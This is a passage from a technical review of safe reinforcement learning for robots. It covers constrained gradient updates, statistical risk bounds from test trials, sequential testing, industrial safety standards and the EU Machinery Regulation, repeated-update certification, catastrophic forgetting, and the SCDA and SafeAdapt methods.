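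The second was active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which records to learn from next. One of the three data sets describes the motion of a robot arm, but the algorithm only selected records from a table. The team added an artificial rule that forbade some records. Their method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while prediction errors fell.

In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without risk control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Risk limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Failure rates of 20% or 60% would be unacceptable for a robot that works near people.

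A long robot trial would cause a further problem because its weight would again be a product of many ratios. A robot chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, so it would have to apply the cap at every step. A language model, by contrast, can write a whole sequence before anyone uses it, so the method can treat the sequence as one action and reject it if necessary.

If the ratio after rescaling can reach 1.05 at each step, w_max can reach 131 over 100 steps. Even if 1,000 calibration trials contained no violations, the allowance for the next trial alone would be about 131/1,131, or 12%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 13,000 trials without a violation. Over 600 steps, w_max could reach five trillion, and no realistic amount of data could offset that. The method would be easier to apply to a robot that makes only a few high-level choices per trial, such as which route to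 take.

### Robust safe gradient flow

A third approach, called robust safe gradient flow, estimates how each update will change the expected cost and restricts the direction of the update. Mestres and colleagues use it in the method that outperformed CPO on the squatting task.

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, which are the weights of its neural network, and let V = J_c(π) − d be the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. V is negative while the policy is safe. Ordinary learning changes θ in the direction ∇J_r, which increases reward fastest. The new method uses the direction ξ closest to ∇J_r that satisfies

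$$k\,V+\nabla V\cdot\xi+\frac{b}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le 0,$$

and then changes θ by αξ, where α is the step size and k and b are positive constants. The condition resembles a control barrier function. The closer the policy is to its budget, the more slowly an update may use up what remains.

Consider a policy with one parameter and k = b = 1, where a small increase in the parameter raises the reward by the same amount and the cost by half as much. Without the cost condition, the update would use ξ = 1. The condition allows this if the policy's cost is 1 below budget. If the cost is only 0.1 below budget, the largest ξ allowed is 0.17, and at the budget no increase is allowed. If the cost is 0.1 over budget, ξ has to be −0.28, so the update reduces the cost even though it also reduces the reward.

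The squared term allows for curvature, because the slope of the cost changes as the parameters move. If L limits how fast the slope can change, then

$$V_{\text{new}}\le V+\alpha\,\nabla V\cdot\xi+\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le(1-\alpha k)\,V ,$$

as long as α is below both 1/k and b/L. The second inequality follows from the condition on ξ. If V is zero or negative before the update, it is still zero or negative afterwards, so a policy that starts within its budget stays there after any number of updates.

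### The bound with estimated costs

This argument uses exact values of V and ∇V, but a robot has to estimate them from trials. Let e be the largest sampling error, ζ the largest bias in the estimated cost and ζ′ the largest bias in each component of the gradient. The gradient has P components, one for each parameter. If the first policy is safe, the guarantee from Mestres and colleagues, which holds over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, limits the excess over the budget to

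$$\zeta+e+\frac{(\sqrt{P}\,\zeta'+e)^2}{2k\,(b-L\alpha)} .$$

If the first policy is over budget, the excess shrinks towards this level. With αk = 0.1, for example, less than 1% of the original excess remains after 50 updates. An engineer who needs every policy to stay within the true budget can tighten the budget by that level in advance.

To achieve the error e, the theorem requires the following number of trials before each update:

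$$N\ge\max\left\{\frac{2B^2\ln(4/\delta)}{e^2},\;\frac{2P\,G^2\ln(4P/\delta)}{e^2}\right\},$$

where B limits the size of the cost estimate from one trial and G limits each component of its gradient estimate. With B = G = 1, e = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, estimating the cost takes about 6,600 trials. Estimating the gradient for a policy with 10,000 parameters takes about 140 million. At ten seconds per trial, one robot would need 18 hours for the cost and 44 years for the gradient, and it would then have to start again for the next update.

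The second figure, 140 million trials, depends heavily on G. It is so high because it allows for large errors in all 10,000 components of the gradient estimate at once. If the engineer could show that no component ever exceeds 0.01, the requirement would drop to about 14,000 trials.

### What the experiments used instead

The practical version starts with an ordinary PPO update and checks whether the change in the parameters meets the condition on ξ. If it does, the robot uses the new policy. If not, the algorithm replaces the change with the closest permitted one, much as a safety filter replaces an unsafe action. When no direction meets the condition, the algorithm takes a step aimed only at reducing the estimated cost.

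For the squatting task, each update used 24 steps, or about half a second, from each of 4,096 simulated robots. The policy network had more than 160,000 parameters in the connections between its hidden layers alone, and for that many parameters the formula with G = 1 would require about 2.6 billion complete trials.

Mestres and colleagues report that the policies were much safer than guaranteed, even though the experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions. They list several sources of bias. Learned critics supply some of the estimates, PPO takes several optimisation steps on the same data, and the gradient calculation omits a discount factor that the theory includes. In a crawling task, they gradually lowered the height limit from 30 cm to 20 cm, but the theorem covers only updates made under a fixed limit.

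The bound on the excess also depends on the choice of k. The humanoid tasks used k = 0.00002 and b = 1. With these values, a sampling error of 0.05 would make the last term in the bound at least 62.5, even with no bias.

Discounting weakens the link between the team's cost limit and the probability of a violation. Without discounting, the limit would keep the risk per trial at or below a chosen level, which was 10% for the humanoid. The team used a discount factor of 0.99 because it worked better in practice, although it gives very little weight to harm late in a 500-step trial. With these settings, their formula bounds the probability of a violation only at about 300%, so meeting the discounted cost limit would not guarantee any particular level of risk.

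## How many trials does a risk bound need, and what do safety standards ask for?

SPoRt's bound on a new policy relies on test trials of the baseline. Showing that the baseline's risk is at most 1% per trial takes a few hundred trials. The failure rates in industrial safety standards are so low that confirming them by testing alone could take centuries of robot time. Engineers therefore apply those rates to simple limits on the robot, such as a maximum speed.

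### From clean trials to a bound

Suppose every trial has the same risk ε of a violation and the trials are independent. The chance that N trials in a row are clean is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to δ gives the number of clean trials needed:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N=\delta,\qquad N=\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the true risk were higher than ε, a clean record of this length would have a probability below δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so N is about 3/ε. Bounding the risk at 1% takes 299 clean trials, at 0.1% takes 2,995, and at one in a million takes about three million. Small tests give much looser bounds. *Physical AI* reports an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

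Raising the confidence level adds fewer trials than lowering the risk bound ε. With the δ of one in ten million that Cloete and colleagues used, showing that the risk is at most 1% takes 1,604 trials without a failure, only about five times as many as at 95% confidence. Cutting ε by a factor of ten always takes about ten times as many trials.

A test that tolerates no violations also rejects many good robots. A robot with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for some violations. If k of the N trials contain one, the upper bound is the value of ε that solves

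$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}=\delta .$$

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer violations if the true risk is ε. With k = 0, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. The table shows how many trials it takes to bound the risk at 1% with 95% confidence.

| Most violations tolerated | Trials needed | Chance that a robot with a true risk of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
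| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) notes that this bound is somewhat loose, so it can require more trials than necessary. A randomised version is tighter, but its result depends partly on a random number.

Verifying a budget on average cost usually takes more trials than verifying a limit on the chance of a violation. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) bounds averages with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible outcomes. If the cost of a trial can be anything from 0 to 100, it takes about 15,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that the true average is at most 1 above the measured one.

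### When the formula applies

The test trials must resemble deployment. Suppose a delivery robot completes 299 clean trials on dry floors, but 10% of its real trips are on wet floors. The trials support a risk of at most 1% on dry floors but provide no information about wet ones. If every wet trip ended in a violation, the overall risk could be as high as 10.9%.

The trials must also be independent. In CORE-RL, the simulator starts each trial from a new random state and draws new random disturbances. Independence is harder to achieve with real robots. *Physical AI* notes that their trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. Suppose an engineer runs 300 trials in 30 sessions of ten, and calibrates the camera once per session. If a bad calibration would cause all ten trials to fail and a good one would cause no failures, the engineer has only 30 independent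 results. If no trial fails, the risk bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

CORE-RL was designed for buyers who can run a policy but cannot inspect it. It counts a trial as a failure if the robot goes over its safety budget or does not complete its task, so a policy cannot pass by ending every trial early. It repeats the test at many levels of sensor and motor noise and certifies only the levels where the Clopper–Pearson bound is below the chosen limit. The result is a map of the conditions in which the policy is reliable enough, but each point on the map has its own chance of error. With 100 noise levels and 90% confidence at each, up to ten levels could be certified wrongly on average, unless the engineer corrects for the number of tests.

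### Why stopping when the results look good breaks the bound

The formulas are valid only if the engineer fixes N in advance. Suppose the engineer plans 299 trials, sees one violation and extends the test to 473 trials, which allows one violation. After a second violation, the engineer extends it again to 628. Each plan alone would pass a robot with a true risk just over 1% about 5% of the time, but the sequence would pass it about 9% of the time because the robot has three chances to pass.

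Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to a fixed-size test in this way is a form of p-hacking, or analysing data repeatedly until a result looks significant. According to *AnyRank* (2026), robotics papers usually rely on statistical approximations that hold only for large samples, although hardware tests are often too small for them.

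One remedy is to divide δ among all the points at which the engineer might stop. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives each sample size n a share of δ proportional to 1/n². The shares add up to δ, so the bound holds at every sample size at once. With these shares, the engineer would need about 1,850 trials without a failure to support a 1% risk bound, compared with 299 if the number of trials were fixed in advance. An engineer who plans to check the results only three times, and gives each check a third of δ, could stop at the first check after 408 failure-free trials.

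A more efficient method works like a bet against the claim that the risk is 1% or more. The engineer starts with a stake of 1 and guesses that the true risk is 0.2%. Each clean trial multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each violation multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true risk is 1% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore check the stake after every trial and stop once it reaches 20. This takes 373 trials if all are clean, and each violation adds about 200. A poor guess about the true risk can increase the number of trials needed but does not invalidate the result.

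Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use the same principle to compare two policies. Their method, N-SCORE, gives each policy a score r between 0 and 1 per trial, and multiplies the stake by

$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}),$$

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier trials only. With ξ = 0.5, a complete success by the new policy against a complete failure by the old one raises the stake by half. Eight such results in a row bring it above 20, which is enough to conclude at 95% confidence that the new policy is better.

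Partial credit reduces the number of trials needed to compare policies, because a policy that completes 90% of a task no longer gets the same score as one that never moves. On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. STEP, the earlier method from Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, handles only success or failure and needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. It returns no decision if the evidence is still weak when the trials run out.

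Such savings matter because robot tests typically use 10 to 60 trials. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy with a conventional test, according to *Physical AI*. But comparing two policies doesn't bound the risk of either. A new policy could be better at the task but more dangerous, or safer than the old one but still not safe enough.

### Can simulation replace hardware trials?

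Simulated trials are cheap, but their results may be biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a method called SureSim. They run a small number of real trials, recreate each one in simulation, and then run many more simulated trials. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{average simulated score}+\text{average of (real score}-\text{simulated score) over the pairs}.$$

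If the policy scores 80% in simulation, but scores on average 10 points lower in real trials than in matching simulations, the estimate of its real score is 70%. More simulation makes the 80% more precise, but only real trials can make the 10-point correction more precise, so the estimate stays uncertain however many simulations the engineer runs.

The team tested SureSim on a robot arm that had to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and 60 paired tests plus 700 extra simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Matching this with real trials alone would have required over 25% more hardware tests. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving in hardware tests was just over 20%. On an easier set of starting positions, the correlation was close to zero and simulation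 did not help.

These results concern average performance, and rare violations are a harder case. A simulator may predict a real violation or miss it. Simulation can measure how often the predicted violations occur, but only paired real trials can limit how often the simulator misses one. Without further assumptions about the simulator, an engineer needs 299 pairs without a miss to show that it misses violations in at most 1% of trials, which is as many real trials as a test without simulation would need.

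Engineers can also use the results so far to choose the next real trial. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this to select camera positions, table heights and object positions, with a budget of 100 trials. This can give a good estimate of average performance over a fixed set of conditions. But trials chosen this way are not a random sample of deployment conditions, so engineers cannot use the results directly in the Clopper–Pearson formula.

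### Certifiers that refuse

Like a Seldonian algorithm, a certifier should return no result when it has too little data. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) presents a certifier for training data. The method scores recorded trials by how safe they look, selects the highest-scoring ones and trains a policy to imitate them. To check the selection, it uses 200 randomly chosen trials, each labelled by whether it went over its cost budget. It aims to show, with 90% confidence, that at most 25% of the selected trials are unsafe.

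The method first tests the top 15% of trials. If they pass, it tries larger selections until one fails, and keeps the last that passed. If the top 15% fail, it certifies nothing. About 30 of the 200 labels fall in this top group, which can pass with up to about four unsafe labels. With only 50 labels, about seven would fall there. The group would still fail even if all seven were safe, because a group that was 25% unsafe would produce seven safe labels about 13% of the time.

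The method certified the data for four of 15 simulated tasks. With a looser limit of 40%, it certified eight of the nine tasks tested. With a limit of 5%, it certified none. The policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, including many without a certificate, so a refusal does not mean the policy is unsafe. A low share of unsafe data does not guarantee a safe policy either. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trials were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20.

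The 90% confidence level limits how often the method issues a false certificate, counting refusals as correct, but it does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. On one task with a four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated tests, and all of those certificates were false. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating how often the method would certify a given data set. If it would do so half the time, at most 20% of its certificates can be false.

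Robot testing can have the same problem. If many of the policies a company tests are unsafe and it keeps the few that pass, a large share of the ones it keeps could be unsafe even though every test was valid.

### Failure rates in safety standards

Industrial standards usually state hourly reliability rates for safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a device that cuts the power when an arm moves too fast. ISO 13849-1, which covers the control systems of machines, defines five performance levels, from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) with similar ranges.

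If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in H hours is e^(−λH). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. The table gives the time needed to show, by testing alone, that a function is within the upper limit of each level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Failure-free hours needed | Robot-years |
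|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 million | 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 3 million | 340 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 30 million | 3,400 |

Industrial robots commonly need level d for their safety functions. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would take about three and a half years to reach three million hours. If the function under test were a learned policy, any online update in that time would restart the count.

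Engineers instead calculate these rates by combining failure data for individual components with the effects of redundancy and regular checks. Suppose a speed monitor has two independent channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and a daily check finds any failed channel. Both channels would fail on the same day about once in 17 million days, or roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The real rate would be higher, because a single cause such as overheating can disable both.

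This calculation does not work for a neural-network policy, because the policy's mistakes come mainly from what it has learned, and a second copy would make the same mistake in the same situation. Also, the rates in IEC 61508 cover only random hardware failures. For design errors, including software bugs, the standard prescribes development and testing methods.

### Certified limits around the learner

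Engineers can instead leave the policy uncertified and put certified limits around it. For example, a separate monitor can stop an arm that exceeds 0.25 m/s, whatever speed the policy commands. An arm with an effective moving mass of 10 kg carries about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s, compared with 20 joules at 2 m/s. The arm can hit someone at 2 m/s only if the policy commands that speed and the monitor fails. The monitor's failure rate does not depend on the policy, so its certificate remains valid after an online update.

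ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition set performance level d as the default for safety functions. The 2025 edition states the requirements for these functions more explicitly and divides robots into two classes. It also incorporates the guidance from ISO/TS 15066 on robots that share space with people, including limits on contact force and pressure.

An arm limited to 0.25 m/s cannot learn a task that requires faster motion. A common compromise is to let the robot move quickly when certified sensors detect nobody nearby, and slow it down when someone approaches.

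### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, deals directly with machines that continue to learn. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It exempts machinery specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, so many experimental robots fall outside it, but it would generally cover a commercial robot that learns at work.

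The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly applies to the learning phase too. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software makes the machine's safety decisions, the machine must record data on them, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

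These rules allow a policy to learn inside fixed limits, but they make it harder to use a filter that learns. Dyna-SAuR, for example, loosens its own filter as data arrive, so a manufacturer would have to show that no such change could create a hazard.

A learning filter would also face a stricter approval process. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that need third-party assessment. Two cover self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. When such a system is built into a machine, the category covers only that system, not the rest of the machine. A learned policy that does the robot's work within conventional certified limits does not fall into either category merely because it learns.

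The Machinery Regulation also treats planned updates differently from unplanned ones. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk requiring new protective measures. Online updates that the manufacturer planned for are therefore not substantial modifications, but the original risk assessment has to cover the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves.

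The rules changed again in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027.

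The 2026 law also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for automation or better performance. This fits the separation between a learned policy and its certified limits, but it means a policy can cause harm without being classed as a safety component.

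### Hazards that speed and force limits miss

The main objection to this approach is that a robot can hurt someone while staying within its limits on speed, force and workspace. It could slowly tip hot tea over someone's lap, hand a person a knife blade-first or put a plastic bowl on a lit stove.

A certified stop can even cause a spill. In a cup 8 cm wide with tea 1 cm below the rim, a steady deceleration of about 2.5 m/s² brings the tea to the rim. An arm that stops from 0.25 m/s in a tenth of a second decelerates at about that rate.

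Speed and force limits are meant to cover only some hazards. The Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment of the whole machine in its intended use and foreseeable misuse. It specifically requires measures against falling objects and the ejection of hot material, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. ISO 10218 likewise requires engineers to assess the tool, the object being handled and the task as part of the application.

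Manufacturers must first try to remove a hazard through design, and add protective measures only where that is impossible. For hot tea, a sealed cup would reduce the risk more than a better policy would. If the cup has to be open, a certified monitor could use the arm's joint sensors to limit how far the gripper tilts. This limit would still hold after any update to the policy.

But the robot must tilt the cup to pour the tea, so the monitor would need to know what the cup contains and whether a person is underneath. That probably requires a camera and a learned model. The model would perform a safety function, and if it kept learning in service, it would need third-party assessment. Treating every cup as full of hot liquid would avoid this, but then the robot could never pour.

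The reply is therefore convincing for a robot with a short, fixed list of tasks, because engineers can examine each one in advance. It is weaker for a household robot meant to learn new tasks, since nobody can list all the objects it might handle. The Regulation deals with this by confining the robot to its defined tasks, which also restricts what it may learn. For task hazards that no certified limit covers, the manufacturer still has to rely on the policy itself. Showing by testing that the risk from those hazards is at most 0.1% per trial still requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

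## Does a risk bound survive repeated updates and a changing world?

A clean test certifies one policy, on one robot, under the conditions of the test. Each online update changes the policy, while wear, new loads and new floors change the robot and its surroundings. A guarantee can cover a long series of updates if engineers test every new policy on fresh data and correct for the growing number of tests, or if every update stays within a set of policies they certified in advance. Both approaches can fail when the robot's physics changes, so the robot also needs a way to detect such changes.

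### Physical risk and certificate error

Call the period between two updates a round. If ε_k limits the chance of a violation in round k, the chance of any violation in K rounds is at most

$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_K .$$

Zhou and colleagues point out that the rounds need not be independent, but each ε_k must be valid for the policy that the learning process produced. A thousand rounds at 0.1% each give a bound of 100%, which rules nothing out. If the true risk is 0.1% in every round and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. More testing might show that the true risk is below 0.1%, but cannot lower it. Tests on a real robot add to the total risk, since a policy with a 1% risk per trial causes about three violations in 299 trials.

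The chance that some certificate is wrong also adds up, to as much as Kδ after K updates if every test uses the same δ. An engineer can hold the total at a chosen δ by giving update k a share that shrinks with k, as with repeated checks of a single test:

$$\delta_k=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

With a total error probability of 5% across all updates, certifying a risk of at most 1% per trial takes about 350 clean trials at the first update, 810 at the tenth and 1,260 at the hundredth. The first 100 updates together take about 107,000 clean trials, or 12 days of continuous running at ten seconds a trial.

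Dividing up the physical risk in the same way takes far more testing. To keep the lifetime risk at 10%, the hundredth round could have a risk of only about six in a million. Even if that round were a single trial, showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 500,000 trials without a failure.

Small losses can also add up when engineers compare each policy only with the one before. If each update may be up to 0.1 percentage points riskier than the last, the risk could rise by 5 percentage points over 50 updates without failing any comparison. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, avoids this by comparing each update's protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version. If engineers replace the reference, a separate test limits the loss between the old one and the new one, so the total allowed loss grows with each replacement.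 Lonkar designed the procedure for software agents that modify their own prompts, tools or memory, and has not yet tried it on a real agent.

### Why old test data cannot certify new updates

Suppose an engineer saves 299 tyre layouts and tests every version of the race car's policy on them. The first version hits a tyre in three layouts. The algorithm trains on those failures, and the next version completes all 299 without hitting a tyre. A policy chosen without using the layouts would have at most a 5% chance of passing this test if its true risk were above 1%. But this policy learned to pass these particular layouts, so it could be certain to pass and still hit a tyre in 5% of new ones.

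Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a test set in this way easily leads to overfitting. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains that dividing δ among the updates does not solve the problem, because each new model depends on the results of earlier tests. The simplest remedy is to collect new test data every time, and the figure of 107,000 trials assumes this.

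Another remedy is to tell the learning algorithm only whether each candidate passed. Each decision still gives it a little information about the test data, but engineers can allow for that. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats the possible decisions as a branching tree and controls the error across the whole tree. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in a method called REUSE. For any fixed sequence of past decisions, the next candidate doesn't depend on the test data, so an ordinary test of it is valid. REUSE divides δ among all the sequences that could have occurred.

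The number of sequences grows quickly. If the test accepted 10 of the first 99 candidates, it could have done so in about 16 trillion ways. With the shares that Sun and colleagues use, certifying a 1% risk for the hundredth candidate would take about 4,700 clean trials on the saved layouts, whereas 1,260 fresh layouts would be enough. The car would have to drive the new policy through all the saved layouts, so reuse saves little when the robot has to run every test itself. Reuse is more useful when engineers reweight recorded trials, as in high-confidence policy improvement, because those trials need no new driving.

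Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task without a robot, in which a language model repeatedly modified a classifier. They ran each method 30 times for 200 rounds. With 2,000 test examples, always accepting the candidate with the largest measured gain produced 75 false improvements out of about 390 and an average final gain of 7.04 percentage points. REUSE produced no false improvements and an average final gain of 7.02 points. A simpler correction that ignored the reuse of test data also produced no false improvements, but its gain was only 2.35 points. The experiment therefore shows that uncorrected testing is risky, but not how much of the risk comes from reusing test data.

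### How a robot forgets safe behaviour

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on new data can change a robot's behaviour in situations the data do not include. Suppose a delivery robot learns to slow down before ramps and then works for months in a building without any. Each update that makes it faster on flat floors may also weaken its response to ramps, and its safety record will not reflect this loss until the robot meets a ramp again. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

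A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered before:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2 .$$

Here θ_i* is the old value of parameter i, λ is a weight, and F_i measures how strongly the parameter affects the old policy's action probabilities. With λ = 1, changing a parameter by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if F_i is 10, but only 0.0005 if F_i is 0.1. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

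Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether such methods also preserve safety. In one simulated task, a two-legged robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained a leg. In another, a four-legged robot lost and regained two legs at a time. In the third, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a mug of coffee in the way.

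The table shows averages over five training runs for the two-legged robot and the arm. Forgetting is the share of the robot's gains on a task that it had lost by the time it returned to that task. Cost measures violations during training. Safe EWC, one of two methods that Coursey and colleagues propose, combines EWC with a fixed penalty for cost.

| Method | Running: reward | Running: forgetting | Running: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
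|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with PID penalty | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

EWC alone did little to improve safety because it preserves the old policy's behaviour, including its violations. Coursey and colleagues' second method gave less protection to parameters linked to behaviour with high safety costs. Its costs stayed close to those of ordinary EWC, so letting a robot forget unsafe behaviour was not enough to make it safe.

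With CPO, the arm's violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned later, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed only 14% of the arm's tasks. An arm that rarely finishes its task may also rarely come near the mug, so the low violations are weak evidence that Safe EWC retained safe behavior. The arm's violations also varied so much between runs that small differences mean little.

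Coursey and colleagues made the problem easier by signalling task changes to the learning algorithms. A robot at work would have to detect those changes itself. They also treated safety as a limit on average cost and left strict limits as an open problem.

### Safe adaptation on a real arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents SCDA, a method for adapting a policy to a real robot without losing what it learned in simulation. SCDA first trains the policy across many randomised versions of a simulator. It then measures how important each parameter is and continues training on the real robot with an EWC penalty. When the cost is well above its limit, the algorithm only reduces cost, and when the cost is well below the limit, it only increases reward. Near the limit it does both, and removes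 the part of each change that works against the other.

In the first test, a KUKA arm used two joints to reach a target and stay there. A trial lasted up to ten seconds and ended early if a joint reached its safety limit. The arm practised on four targets in turn, with 100 trials on each, so a full training run took at most about 67 minutes of motion. The team set the cost limit for this stage to a tenth of the limit used in simulation.

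When adapted for reward alone, the arm learned to speed up and overshoot the target, which triggered the joint limits, and it did not recover. With the safety cost but no EWC, the arm adapted quickly to each new target but got worse at the others. Only SCDA improved overall performance across all four targets compared with the policy from simulation. It adapted more slowly, which could be a problem if the original policy is unsafe on the real robot. The arm also became more cautious, and sometimes slowed down near a target or avoided approaching it.

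In the second test, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box on a stand without hitting the stand. After 100 adaptation trials of up to 20 seconds with the box in one position, the success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost fell to zero. These figures cover five training runs. Every reported rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests the team may have tested as few as five grasps per policy.

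SCDA provides no certificate. It also assumes that the real robot stays within the range of conditions randomised in simulation, and it cannot detect when the robot leaves that range. The tests covered only changes of target and the transfer from simulation to hardware, so they do not show how SCDA would handle an arm that wears out over months.

### SafeAdapt: certify a box of policies in advance

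Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, replace EWC's penalty with a hard limit. They give every parameter of a safe policy an allowed interval and prove that every policy within these intervals is safe on the old task. With two parameters the intervals form a rectangle, and with thousands they form a box in many dimensions. The method has three steps:

1. An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to failure at the next step. The algorithm uses this rule to list every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
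2. The algorithm makes the box as large as it can while a lower bound on safety still holds throughout the box.
3. The robot learns its new task with PPO. After each update, the algorithm moves any parameter outside its interval to the nearest end. If the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 and the update gives 0.65, the parameter becomes 0.6.

The second step uses interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron adds its first input times θ₁ to its second input times θ₂, and the inputs are 1 and 2. If θ₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and θ₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm passes this interval to the next layer and continues until it has limits on the score of every action.

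It then checks the total probability of the safe actions. In a state with two safe actions, this total must exceed 2/3 for every policy in the box. At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/3, and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/3, so a policy that always takes the most probable action will take a safe one.

SafeAdapt prevents forgetting but doesn't make exploration safe. Its proof covers any number of updates inside the box, so δ doesn't have to be divided among them and the old task doesn't have to be tested again. But the proof holds only if the robot always takes its most probable action, and PPO explores by choosing actions at random. The guarantee also doesn't cover hazards in the new task, where the robot may fail repeatedly while it learns.

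### SafeAdapt's results and how far it could scale

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross the ice without falling through holes, which are in different places in the old and new tasks. The table shows averages over ten runs on lakes of three sizes. Each cell gives the results for ordinary PPO, EWC and SafeAdapt, in that order.

| Lake size | Safe trips on the old lake after adaptation | Success on the new lake |
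|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0% / 30% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 0% / 10% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 0% / 12% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 88% |

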